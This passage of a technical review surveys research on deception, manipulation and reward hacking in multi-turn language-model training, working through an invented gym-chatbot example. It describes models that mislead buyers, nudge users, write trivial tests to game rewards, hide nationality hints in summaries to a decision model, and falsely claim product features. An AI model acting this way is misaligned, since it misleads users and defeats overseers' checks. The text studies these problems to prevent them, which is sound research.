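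Sharma and colleagues caution that they don't know how the same users would have rated a different reply. They also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Using it to choose among as many as 32 candidates did not substantially change the share of replies that could cause these harms. Such a model seems less risky than raw user feedback, but it doesn't reliably correct the problem.

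Jiang and colleagues describe a controlled experiment with people that supports the same conclusion. When advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden objective, the odds that participants chose an inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

### Scoring what the listener believes

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measured deception by its effect on the listener. In one of their tasks, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. A language model estimates what the buyer believes about the house before and after the conversation. With the true facts $\phi$ coded as 0 or 1, the buyer's initial beliefs $b_0$ and the beliefs $b_n$ after $n$ messages from the seller, the measure is

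$$\text{belief misalignment} = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\|\phi - b_n\|_1 - \|\phi - b_0\|_1\Big),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the errors over all the facts. Suppose a house is small and has no garage, so both facts are 0, and the buyer starts at 0.5 on each. If one message raises her beliefs to 0.9 for a large house and 0.7 for a garage, her total error rises from 1.0 to 1.6 and the misalignment is 0.6. The measure can detect a misleading hint as well as an outright lie. Across 60 dialogues, it had a correlation of 0.79 with people's ratings of deception, higher than four other measures.

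Models that weren't told to deceive were still deceptive in about 26% of their turns across four tasks. Ordinary instruction training, which usually includes preference data, didn't reliably reduce deception. In the house task, belief misalignment rose from 0.20 in the base version of Llama 3.1 70B to 0.67 in the instruction-trained version. In a nutrition advice task, it fell from 0.52 to 0.33.

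The researchers then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the house task. The task reward measures the seller's success, and both scores are on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model or training | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-trained model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO for task reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
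| KTO against deception | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| PPO against deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO reduced deception by 77.6% compared with the instruction-trained model. The average task reward fell by about a quarter, although Abdulhai and colleagues write that performance did not suffer significantly. Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues kept the reward at 0.52 and reduced misalignment to 0.25, which may be a better tradeoff.

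Training with KTO for task reward alone left deception almost unchanged, but it also lowered the task reward it was meant to raise. The result therefore isn't good evidence that rewarding sales is safe, because a seller that had become more persuasive might have deceived the buyer more.

As in the advice experiment, the score covers a whole conversation and depends on how the listener changes, but here false beliefs lower it, however pleased the listener is. The results so far come from simulated listeners, and the researchers used the same measure for training and testing. The measure also requires a list of true facts, which is easy to write for an invented house. For a real tenant asking about Friday, someone would first have to find out whether the notice was valid.

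## What each kind of pair rewards when the user changes

A judge can identify a user's false beliefs by checking them against a list of facts, but no such list exists for what the user wants. If a conversation changes what the user wants, the judge can score it by the old wishes or the new ones, and that choice may change which reply scores higher.

### A hesitant customer

In an invented example, a woman asks a gym's chatbot about a twelve-month membership. She is tempted but says she doesn't want a long commitment. The assistant can inform her by setting out the price and cancellation terms, or nudge her by saying that people like her always end up loving it and that she'll regret waiting. She signs up 20% of the time after the informative reply and 60% of the time after the nudge. At the end, she rates the conversation 9 if she has signed up, because she is now excited about the membership,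 and 6 if she hasn't.

A judge who reads only the two replies prefers the informative one because it answers the user's question. That reply wins every turn-level pair, regardless of the chance of a sign-up.

If the reward is her final rating instead, it averages $0.6 \times 9 + 0.4 \times 6 = 7.8$ after the nudge and $0.2 \times 9 + 0.8 \times 6 = 6.6$ after the informative reply. REFUEL would learn that the nudge leads to a rating 1.2 points higher on average and would make it more likely, although its loss covers only that one reply.

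We can also pair a whole conversation that opens with the nudge with one that opens with the informative reply. The nudge wins if she signs up only in its conversation, which happens in $0.6 \times 0.8 = 48\%$ of pairs. It loses in $0.4 \times 0.2 = 8\%$, and the other 44% are ties. If training discards ties, as ETO does, the nudge wins six of every seven remaining pairs. If the reference policy chooses each reply half the time, a DPO loss on the first reply alone, with these labels and $\beta = 1$, would raise the share of nudges to 86%. With the more usual $\beta = 0.1$, the model would nudge almost every time.

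Training on a segment that starts after the first reply neither rewards nor penalizes that reply, because both sides of the pair share it as history. It can still teach the assistant to press the user in its second message. In SDPO, GPT-4o picks the message where the segment starts, so training skips the nudge in the first reply only if GPT-4o places the fault in a later message.

Finally, suppose a judge scores the finished conversation by what she wanted when she arrived. She didn't want to make a commitment, so the judge gives 4 if she signs up and 7 if she doesn't. Informing now averages 6.4 and nudging 5.2. The percentages for whole-conversation pairs also reverse, with informing winning 48% of them and losing 8%.

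### Separating the scope, the horizon and the judge

For any judge who reads to the end and scores only whether she signed up, the advantage of nudging is

$$(0.6 - 0.2) \times (\text{score if she signs up} - \text{score if she doesn't}).$$

With her final ratings this is $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$, and with her original wishes it is $0.4 \times (-3) = -1.2$. The table shows what happens to this quantity in each case:

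| Loss covers | Judge reads | Judge scores | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | The reply | How well it answers | Informing |
| First reply | The whole conversation | Her final rating | Nudging |
| Every reply | The whole conversation | Her final rating | Nudging |
| Replies after the first | The whole conversation | Her final rating | Neither first reply |
| First reply or every reply | The whole conversation | Her original wishes | Informing |

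The label horizon determines whether the label reflects the user's actual decision. The choice of judge determines whether a sign-up counts for or against the reply that led to it, and the loss scope determines which messages are then changed by training. The nudge stays ahead when the loss covers every reply instead of only the first. It also keeps its 1.2-point advantage when the luck in her decision is removed, as in REFUEL.

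The horizon matters less if the judge is good at forecasting. A judge who reads only the first reply, but who wants the user to be satisfied and correctly guesses the chances of 20% and 60%, will also choose the nudge. A long horizon isn't harmful in itself, since a judge who cares about the user's original wishes has to read on to find out whether she signed up.

### Should the earlier or the later self judge?

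Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asked which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve. They extended the Markov decision process to a dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP),

$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle.$$

The sets $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ contain the ordinary states and the actions. $\Theta$ contains the person's possible cognitive states, which include preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects their evaluations. A cognitive state is close to what earlier sections call the user state. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ gives the probability of each next state and next cognitive state, so an action can change the person as well as the situation. $R_\theta(s,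 a, s')$ is the score a person in cognitive state $\theta$ gives to what happened.

The same event can therefore have several scores. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. The gym example is ambiguous in this way if the woman changes her mind after joining about whether the assistant should have nudged her.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores the first push −100, but once it has changed him, he scores each later one +100. A system that adds up these scores gains from converting him if there are at least three steps, even though by the original Bob's standards it should never start.

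Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's cognitive state develop differently than it would under inaction. This definition covers good changes as well as bad ones, so a successful mathematics lesson counts as influence.

### Eight objectives

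The paper compares eight ways to choose whose evaluation counts:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Rewards turning the person into someone who gives higher scores |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early wishes |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Rules out helping them develop better wishes, and can still reward influence |
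| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with any influence on their development forbidden | May leave the system nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Some influence pays off within one step |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Someone has to make that choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each of which must do at least as well as under inaction | Often allows only inaction |

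ParetoUD stands for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. It selects from the policies that leave no version of the person worse off than inaction would, choosing one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off.

Carroll and colleagues match these objectives to training methods, with some simplifying assumptions. If users rate each message as they receive it and training adds up the ratings, the objective resembles real-time reward. Williams and colleagues' averaged ratings fit this description. A single rating of the whole conversation at the end corresponds to final reward, the objective under which the gym's assistant learns to nudge. Ordinary RLHF on single replies resembles myopic reward. Learning a user's preferences once and then optimizing long simulated conversations for them resembles initial reward.

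When a judge other than the user provides the labels, the direct incentive is to influence the judge. But the judge's criteria can still reward changes in the user, as when Gemini Ultra preferred lessons with confident and talkative students.

Real-time reward can favour influence that every version of the person opposes. In another of the paper's examples, someone in an ordinary state gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. In an altered state, those scores rise to 25 and 20. Both versions prefer to be left alone, but constant influence earns about 20 points a step, while inaction earns only 5. A chatbot could raise its reward in the same way by putting users in a generous mood, because they would then rate everything more highly.

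A rule that relies on the person's initial wishes to prevent manipulation can also penalize honest information that changes their mind. Suppose the gym's assistant can also refuse to answer, in which case the woman never signs up. By her original wishes, refusing scores 7 and informing only 6.4, because the judge counts every sign-up as a loss, even when the facts alone convinced her. ParetoUD rejects informing for the same reason.

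Serving a person's initial wishes can also lead the system to change the person. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. The assistant encourages him to become one, although he will hate the life once he has it. It would then keep him unhappy for the sake of an ambition he no longer has.

ParetoUD does better when the different selves agree. For example, suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher would disagree about which career is best, but every version of Taylor thinks staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore allows the assistant to encourage either career.

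Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no definitive answer to what is optimal. Developers must either add value only where it is unambiguous, which often means doing little, or make contestable judgments about which influence is acceptable. The analysis assumes perfect knowledge of a person's evaluations and how they change, so better measurement wouldn't remove the difficulty. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

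The numbers in their eight examples of objectives are invented, like those for the gym. The examples prove only that each objective can fail, not how often real users change in these ways.

### How the horizon changes the incentive

Carroll and colleagues find that shortening the horizon helps only sometimes. A system that optimizes over a short horizon can't learn forms of influence that take many steps. It also has less time to make up for the reward it loses by influencing someone, as in Bob's case. They prove a general version of this for a simple deterministic model with two cognitive states, where the person can't return to the first state after leaving it. If the long-run average reward after influence is higher than any available without it, influence is optimal under real-time reward once the horizon is long enough.

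However, a short horizon can hide the damage that influence does. For example, clickbait earns a click now but makes the reader trust the site less later, so a system will choose it unless it looks more than one step ahead.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. Suppose a video site always recommends the video that it predicts will lead to the most watch time over the whole session. It deploys this rule, collects new data, retrains the predictor and repeats. Each choice optimizes a single prediction, but Carroll and colleagues show that the repeated process is a form of policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning procedure. With accurate predictions, it converges to the policy that long-horizon training would find.

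The same reasoning applies to REFUEL and IterPO, which train on one reply at a time, use labels based on the finished conversation, and repeat with the improved model. In the gym example, the first round might teach the assistant to follow a nudge with a sign-up link. The opening nudge would then lead to more sign-ups in the next round, so its label would improve too. In this way, the assistant can learn a plan that takes several messages even though each loss covers only one.

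### Path-specific objectives: leaving the user's change out of the score

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed keeping the reward but not counting the part an agent earns by changing the person. They call part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Political beliefs are one of their examples.

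A path-specific objective scores an action $a$ as if the delicate state $Z$ had developed as it would after some default action $\bar a$:

$$\max_a\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, u(a, Z_{\bar a}) \,\big].$$

Everything else responds to the real action. Suppose the delicate state at the gym is whether the woman wants to join, and the default is the informative reply. The score then uses a 20% chance that she signs up, whatever the assistant says. Both replies score 6.6, so the nudge loses its advantage. If the score also includes how well each reply answers her question, the informative reply scores higher.

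The default for the delicate state can come from a trusted policy, from a forecast of how that state usually develops, or from holding it fixed. For preference pairs, a simulated user could continue both conversations with the same attitude to membership. The simulation would be odd, because she would read a nudge but react as though she had read a price list.

The paper's main example is a small path-finding problem in which an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. The path-specific agent scores its options as if the person will stay on the path, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way, because it still responds to changes that have already happened.

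In a second experiment, simulated users became more interested in whatever topics a recommendation system showed them. An ordinary system gradually made their tastes more predictable. Path-specific objectives slowed this drift but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The objectives added less than 15% to the training time, without a meaningful loss of accuracy.

Removing the incentive therefore makes the agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that stability is hard to prove. A chatbot with no incentive to change someone's politics could still do so by repeatedly showing them what they find most interesting.

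Developers using this method also have to decide which states are delicate, which is partly a moral choice, and then observe them, which is hard for beliefs and wishes. Except for effects within a single time step, experiments can't identify the path-specific effect, because nobody can observe one person reacting to two different messages at once. Estimating it requires a simulator or further assumptions. The method also doesn't reward beneficial changes to the delicate state, so if a student's understanding were treated as delicate, a tutor would get no reward for improving it.

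### MONA: a far-sighted judge and one-step training

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, kept the judge's foresight and shortened the optimization instead. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains each action to maximize

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. This resembles the turn-level score described earlier, with its quality $q$ and forecast $\hat F$. Rewards that arrive after later actions don't flow back to this one. The overseer also has to make the forecast without seeing what the action actually led to.

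MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which several actions together earn a high reward in a way the designers didn't want. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. With the same reward for each step, the model trained with MONA earned lower measured rewards but produced better code, according to separate tests.

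In another experiment, a model summarized a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, but the MONA model didn't.

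This protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. The researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the decision-making model and used the outcome of that copy's decision as the approval. The summarizing model quickly learned to pass hints to the frozen one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank forms of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. An overseer's own prediction is among the safest, a continuation simulated by the AI is much less safe, and playing out the real trajectory is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

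By this ranking, the labels in REFUEL and CollabLLM lose most of the protection because they come from simulated continuations. The forecast labels in Education Dialogue match MONA most closely. The results there also give a rough idea of how much the protection lowers performance, since Gemini Ultra strongly preferred the version of the larger teacher model trained on whole conversations.

MONA might not prevent the nudge at the gym, because an overseer who wants satisfied customers and foresees the 60% sign-up rate will approve of nudging. MONA does prevent the agent from learning, from the outcomes, a kind of persuasion that the overseer didn't foresee or wouldn't have approved. The agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. If that is the user, one flattering reply may be enough to win approval, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't solve sycophancy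 within a single reply.

The restriction makes a MONA agent less capable because the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using the method for the systems of the time and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

Their results also relied on reasonably good approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested learned approval in the third of the original environments, a small grid where an agent can block a camera and then collect a reward twice:

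| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval stayed honest mostly because it failed at the task. The first two results come from the original researchers' data, with about a million training steps, while Heath's pilot runs had at most 3,072. More training might make the agent more competent or bring the hacking back, so the pilot doesn't settle whether learned approval is safe.

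### Hindsight as the alternative

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) recommend the opposite of MONA's restriction. They argue against relying on forecasts, because an assistant can earn a good rating by making the user too optimistic. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a rating.

In their shopping task, a customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks a chatbot about three products. Only the chatbot can see the specifications. The true utility of a purchase is −1 if the product fails the requirement. Otherwise, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing has a utility of 0.

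When simulated customers gave feedback straight after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction while true utility fell below zero. The trained model claimed that products had features they lacked. When the customers instead learned whether the product met their requirement before giving feedback, satisfaction and utility both rose. Liang and colleagues found that this hindsight feedback helped with both PPO and DPO, and that it improved both utility and satisfaction in a study with human participants.

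Farquhar and colleagues reply that hindsight may help with misleading single replies but leaves training open to multi-step reward hacking, as in the loan experiment. For future superhuman models, they consider it safer to use foresight and address single-step problems in other ways. The evidence for hindsight seems stronger for a shop assistant that describes televisions, because the harm came from false claims that the outcome reveals.

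Hindsight is less useful when the conversation has changed what the user wants. Suppose half the women who signed up after the nudge later regret it and lower their rating from 9 to 3, while nobody who signed up after the informative reply has regrets. Nudging then averages $0.3 \times 9 + 0.3 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 6 = 6.0$, below informing's 6.6. But if all the women who signed up after the nudge come to enjoy being members, the average stays at 7.8, and hindsight ratings favor the nudge as strongly as before. The utility in *RLHS* assumes fixed preferences, so its argument covers false expectations but doesn't settle whether a reply should be judged by the user's earlier or later preferences.

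*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) similarly distinguishes a person's preferences, which define the goal, from their perceptions, which provide the feedback. A relationship with an AI can change both. Showing people the real outcome corrects their perceptions, but the goal will still have changed if their preferences have.

### When influence is the point

Influence is not bad in itself. Suppose instead that the woman has had knee surgery and doesn't want to do the exercises her physiotherapist prescribed. Informing persuades 20% of such patients and encouragement persuades 60%. Many people would now want the assistant to encourage her, although every average is the same as in the gym example. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, and name educational assistants and therapy chatbots as systems whose main value may lie in changing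 people.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) go further and argue that AI developers should aim to govern how preferences develop, not just satisfy them. Schools cultivate fairness and self-control, and public health campaigns try to change people's wish to smoke. Existing wishes may come from addiction, misinformation or inequality, which weakens the case for always deferring to the user's earlier self. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to a population, and criticizes personalized assistants for treating the preferences they currently infer as the target.

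Even asking a question can change what someone wants. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment when they read its survival rate but not when they read the equivalent death rate. Asking whether "football" means soccer probably doesn't change what the user wants, but asking what tone an article should have may create a preference. The informative reply at the gym isn't perfectly neutral either, because \$30 a month may sound cheaper than \$360 a year.

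These arguments make a ban on all influence implausible, but they don't show that a user's final rating can identify good influence. Several recent works look instead at how the change happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion by honest argument. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on human–robot interaction, accepts that influence can be ethical if it is open, helps people pursue their own aims and lets them knowingly refuse it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow legitimate changes in moral preferences and may ignore others, but that telling them apart requires knowing what caused the change.

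A judge could apply such a standard to the gym example. Suppose it gives 9 if accurate information persuaded her to join, 4 if pressure did, and 6 if she didn't join. Informing then averages highest at 6.6, followed by silence at 6 and nudging at 4.8. Because this judge doesn't penalize an honest change of mind, it avoids the lock-in that came from scoring by her original wishes. For the knee patient, it would favour encouragement that relied on accurate reasons to exercise.

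Pressure is hard to recognize in a transcript, and general-purpose models averaged at most 62% accuracy at it in Jiang and colleagues' tests. If the judge mistook pressure for information 38% of the time, and information for pressure just as often, informing would average 6.22 and nudging 5.94. Informing's lead would shrink from 1.8 points to 0.28, and training could push the model toward the kinds of pressure that the judge most often mistakes for information.
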